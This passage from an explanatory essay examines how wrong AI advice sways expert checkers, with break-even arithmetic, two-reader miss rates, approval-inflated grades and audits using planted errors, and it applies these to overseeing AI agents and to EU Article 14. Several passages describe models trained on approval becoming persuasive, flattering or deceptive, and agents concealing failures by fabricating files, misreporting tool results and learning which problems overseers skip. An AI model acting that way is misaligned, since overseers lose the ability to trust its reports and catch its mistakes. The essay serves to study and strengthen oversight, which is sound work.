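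The Lahore trial of physicians comes closest to filling this gap, but its errors were planted and it had no comparison group working without the model. A better experiment would give specialists long answers containing a model's own mistakes, and have comparable specialists work on the same questions without seeing the model's answers. Such an experiment is expensive because somebody has to know the right answers. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers to become harder to obtain as models improve.

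The models in these experiments were also weaker than those in use by late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes and contradict themselves less often, so their remaining mistakes are probably harder to catch. These experiments can't show how much harder.

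## What swayed checkers do to an oversight process

Few organisations can wait for better experiments before deciding how to supervise AI. A hospital has to decide whether to show a program's advice and whether to pay for a second reader, and a developer has to decide how far to trust experts' grades of its model. Wrong advice that sways experts affects all these decisions, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much.

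### When advice stops helping

Call the accuracy that experts gain from right advice g and the accuracy they lose to wrong advice l, both in percentage points and both compared with unaided work on the same cases. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, showing its advice changes overall accuracy by

(1 − e) × g − e × l

The gain and the loss cancel out when

e = g / (g + l)

AI advice helps on average if the AI's error rate is below a break-even point, and does harm if it is above. Suppose right advice adds 8 points and wrong advice takes away 32, the size of the drop that Taib and colleagues found on missed cancers. The break-even error rate is then 8/40, or 20%.

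In the German wound experiment, the rough estimates of a 15-point gain and an 18-point loss give a break-even error rate of about 45%, slightly below the actual rate of 50%.

The break-even rate also depends on who is checking, so an AI that helps the average reviewer can make the best reviewers worse. On the difficult sentences in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, where the AI was wrong about 40% of the time, its reasoning and verdict helped the first group of workers but harmed a more practised group. That error rate was therefore below the first group's break-even rate and above the second's.

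A tool can pass this test even as its remaining mistakes become harder to catch, because the result depends on both how rare the mistakes are and how experts handle them. The table shows a hypothetical program that becomes more accurate while its users become less watchful. Working alone, the users would catch 71% of either version's mistakes.

| | Earlier version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
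| Share of cases the AI gets wrong | 10% | 2% |
| Gain from right advice | 8 points | 8 points |
| Loss from wrong advice | 32 points | 60 points |
| Break-even error rate | 20% | 12% |
| Change in overall accuracy | +4.0 points | +6.6 points |
| AI mistakes per 1,000 cases | 100 | 20 |
| Mistakes the experts still catch | 39 | 2 |

Patients are better off with the improved version, since 18 mistakes get through instead of 61. But experts who catch only two mistakes in 20 barely check the program, and they would have trouble noticing if it got worse. Hall quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists used to a good program might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. If an update pushed the improved version's error rate above 12%, its advice would start to do harm.

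The formula also treats every case as equally important. If losing a right answer does c times as much harm as gaining one does good, the break-even rate becomes g / (g + c × l). With a gain of 8 points, a loss of 32 and a c of 10, the rate falls from 20% to 2.4%. Anyone worried mainly about rare but very harmful mistakes should therefore want a much more accurate AI before showing its advice, or a way to check its work without showing the advice.

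### What a second checker adds

A common response to an unreliable reviewer is to add another. Of the cancers the program missed, Taib's median reader missed 29% when working alone and 61% when working with the program. If two readers miss mistakes independently, the share that both miss is the product of their miss rates.

| Two readers | Share of the AI's mistakes that both miss |
|---|---|
| Both work without the AI | 0.29 × 0.29 = 8% |
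| One works with the AI, one without | 0.61 × 0.29 = 18% |
| Both work with the AI | 0.61 × 0.61 = 37% |

The program roughly doubled a single reader's miss rate, but it more than quadruples the pair's. A hospital that knew only how well two unaided readers perform would greatly overestimate the protection from two readers who both use the program.

These rates come from a small, deliberately difficult test with ten readers and only 14 cancers that the program had missed. AuntMinnie describes it as a pilot study, and the researchers want to use it to help design later ones. Readers also behave differently when a test is full of cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists who read such a set without AI had markedly higher sensitivity and markedly lower specificity than the original screening assessments. All the miss rates in the table could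 therefore be higher in routine work.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that the two readers miss mistakes independently. Some mistakes are hard for everybody, with or without AI, and advice that both readers see pulls them towards the same wrong answer. The share that both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across mistakes. Suppose half of the AI's mistakes are so convincing that each reader misses them 90% of the time, and each reader misses the other half 32% of the time. The average is still 61%, but both readers now miss 46% of the mistakes instead of 37%. If all readers responded identically to each mistake, both would miss 61% and the second reader would catch no additional mistakes.

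Wrong AI advice can sway both readers, which is a reason to keep the advice from one of them. That reader would also lose the benefit of correct advice, but would be more likely to catch what the other missed because of wrong advice. If both readers are swayed and agree, their agreement can also give false reassurance because it looks like independent confirmation.

### Grades that reward convincing mistakes

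Experts who grade a model's answers face the same pull, and their mistakes then affect the model's score. If graders approve every right answer and catch only some of the wrong ones, the approval rate is

1 − (share of answers that are wrong) × (share of those mistakes that graders catch)

A model that is wrong 20% of the time would get 86% approval from graders who catch 71% of its mistakes, and 92% from graders who catch 39%, though its accuracy is 80% in both cases. A developer who saw the score rise from 86% to 92% might conclude that the model had improved, when the graders were only catching fewer of its mistakes.

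No study seems to have directly measured how much experts' grades of language models rise when the experts see the model's answer first, so these figures, borrowed from mammography, only illustrate how it would happen. Graders also reject some right answers, and they probably do this less when they see the model's answer first, so a higher grade isn't always inflated. To tell whether it is, an evaluator needs some questions whose answers experts have established without seeing the model's.

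Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment on a closely related task, in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If graders can approve an answer with one click but have to write a justification for rejecting it, that extra effort could inflate their grades.

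Training on these approvals makes the problem worse. The table compares two ways of answering when graders catch 71% of plainly written mistakes and 39% of persuasive ones.

| How the model answers | Wrong answers | Answers that graders approve |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 20% | 86% |
| Persuasively | 20% | 92% |
| Persuasively and less accurately | 30% | 88% |

Training on approval would favour the persuasive style even though it is no more accurate than the plain one, and would still favour it if it were clearly less accurate. At these catch rates, the persuasive model could be wrong in up to 36% of its answers before the plain model earned more approval.

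*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could become a feedback loop in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. A tired overseer approves plans quickly, as long as the rationale reads well. Training treats those approvals as successes, so the agent produces more confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which the overseer scrutinises even less. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they reward approval and approval differs from correctness.

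This is an argument, not an experimental result. The medical studies can't test it, because their programs weren't trained on the participating experts' approval. But each step is plausible, and Bengio and colleagues report that training too hard for human approval can make models flatter their users or behave deceptively. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should use approvals in training only if they audit those approvals against an independent measure of how well the overseers are checking.

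### Do the medical results apply to advanced AI?

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan. It therefore presents its conclusions about ultrasound as an extrapolation from mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology. Applying these results outside medicine, to overseeing an agent that writes software or plans research, is a much larger extrapolation.

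Experts may well do worse at overseeing an agent. They have to follow its plan, reasoning, tool use and output, often faster than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that its users stop paying attention to what they approve. Agents can also misreport what a tool returned, and later steps may build on the false report.

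Length doesn't always make oversight harder, though. Suppose an output contains five independent mistakes and a reviewer has a 39% chance of catching each one. They will find all five less than 1% of the time, but will find at least one about 92% of the time. If one mistake is enough to send the whole output back, an output with several mistakes is more likely to be sent back than an output with one. The worst case is a long output with a single mistake, and better models will produce more of those.

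In the medical experiments, experts seemed to resist wrong advice mainly by knowing the right answer. A checker who knows less than the model has less of that protection, and a disagreement is more likely to be the checker's own mistake. Deferring to the model is then sensible on average, even though it lets the model's mistakes through.

The medical programs also did not hide their mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, and they argue that an agent could learn which problems its overseer is unlikely to inspect. Catch rates from mammography could greatly overstate how often an overseer would catch such an agent's mistakes. Fluent language may also matter. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

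AI oversight, however, may not have to rely as heavily on expert judgment as radiology does. An engineer can test a program by running it, which a radiologist can't do with a mammogram. Persuasive arguments have no effect on a proof checker, which is software that verifies every step of a formal proof. The mathematician then has to check only that the formal statement means what it should, which usually takes far less work than checking the proof. A separate AI model can read an agent's entire log without fatigue.

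Each of these checks has gaps. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the mistakes in code that had passed its tests. Bengio and colleagues note that systems from different developers seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses, so two models could miss the same mistakes, just as two readers could. Many important outputs, such as a research plan or a recommendation to prescribe warfarin to a frail patient, have no mechanical check.

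People might also adapt. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the view that users will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Taib's results don't rule out adaptation either, because the readers had little experience with AI.

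The percentages in the medical results don't carry over to AI oversight, but the direction probably does, since an AI's verdict also made lay fact-checkers worse at catching its mistakes. When a mechanical check exists, the expert's time is probably better spent judging whether it tests the right thing. Without one, it would be optimistic to assume that experts will catch a larger share of an advanced model's mistakes than radiologists catch of a mammography program's.

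### Measures an organisation could take

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice protected doctors unevenly against wrong advice and made some of them reject good advice. It may be more useful for monitoring oversight, because it records when the AI's advice changed somebody's mind. It takes a lot of work for long outputs, since an engineer who writes an independent version of a program repeats the agent's work. Reviewers could produce their own answers for a random sample of tasks and, for the rest, write down beforehand what a correct answer must contain.

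Withholding the AI's verdict takes fewer resources. The less practised fact-checkers in Jain's study benefited from seeing only the quoted evidence. Similarly, an engineer can review an agent's code before reading its summary or its claim to have fixed the problem. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing such summaries with the raw log of what the agent did, which would show how far to trust the summaries.

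Neither measure shows how many mistakes still get through. To find out, an organisation can plant known errors in the AI's output and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Bengio and colleagues mention such "reliance drills" as a way to monitor overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or more training.

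The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real mistakes the reviewers missed. If they catch 39% of the planted errors and find 10 real ones in the same work, there were probably about 26 real ones, and they missed 16. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. That assumption is safer if the planted errors are genuine mistakes that were discovered later, rather than invented ones.

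Such an audit needs many reviews to be precise. If reviewers catch 39 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 30% to 49%. At one planted error in every 50 outputs, reaching 100 takes 5,000 reviews, so most organisations could measure a team's catch rate but not each reviewer's. If real mistakes also occur in one output in 50, planting doubles the number of errors that reviewers encounter. This may make them more alert, which helps if the planting continues but would cause a one-off audit to overstate their usual catch rate.

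A low catch rate for planted errors also doesn't show that the AI swayed anyone, unless other reviewers do better on the same cases without the AI's answer. The organisation would have to remove every planted error before anyone acts on the work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff. Reviewers may learn to look for whatever the audit measures and overlook other mistakes.

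Planted errors test the reviewers, not the AI. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its program on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. A hospital needs both tests to apply the break-even formula. The program test gives the AI's error rate, and the audit with planted errors shows how much the AI's mistakes sway reviewers, using unaided reviewers for comparison.

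Some oversight can also cover many cases at once. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish a radiologist who corrects one report from developers who look for problems across many reports and compliance staff who can order changes. A developer who compares the program's results with patients' later diagnoses can find a type of cancer that it keeps missing, even if every radiologist accepted the program's results. This check comes too late for the first patients whose cancer was missed, and it doesn't help against a mistake that does harm only once.

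### Article 14 and the International AI Safety Report

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that helps overseers stay aware that they might trust the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system.

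Awareness of AI's pitfalls is a weak safeguard on its own. Neither the video about them nor the Lahore trial's training on language models kept wrong advice from misleading doctors. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee the system effectively. It doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many mistakes overseers catch, but a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that they can oversee it effectively.

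The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Separate checks are better than joint ones, but both people may still know which face the system picked. Showing each of them several faces without marking the system's choice would make their judgements more independent.

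None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III to 2 December 2027, 16 months after the original date given in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Some diagnostic programs now in use could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years.

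In the International AI Safety Report, which doesn't recommend specific policies, Bengio and colleagues consider human oversight important where a wrong decision could do serious harm, such as in healthcare, finance and policing. They also say that oversight is often impractical, for instance in a chat service with millions of users, and that human mistakes can add to the AI's. They expect the strength of automation bias to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions.

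They propose combining several imperfect safeguards, including filters, automated monitors and limits on what an agent can do. They also discuss methods that use AI to help people judge difficult work, but say these methods have limited reliability. They add that nobody outside the companies that train today's most advanced models knows how much that training depends on these methods.
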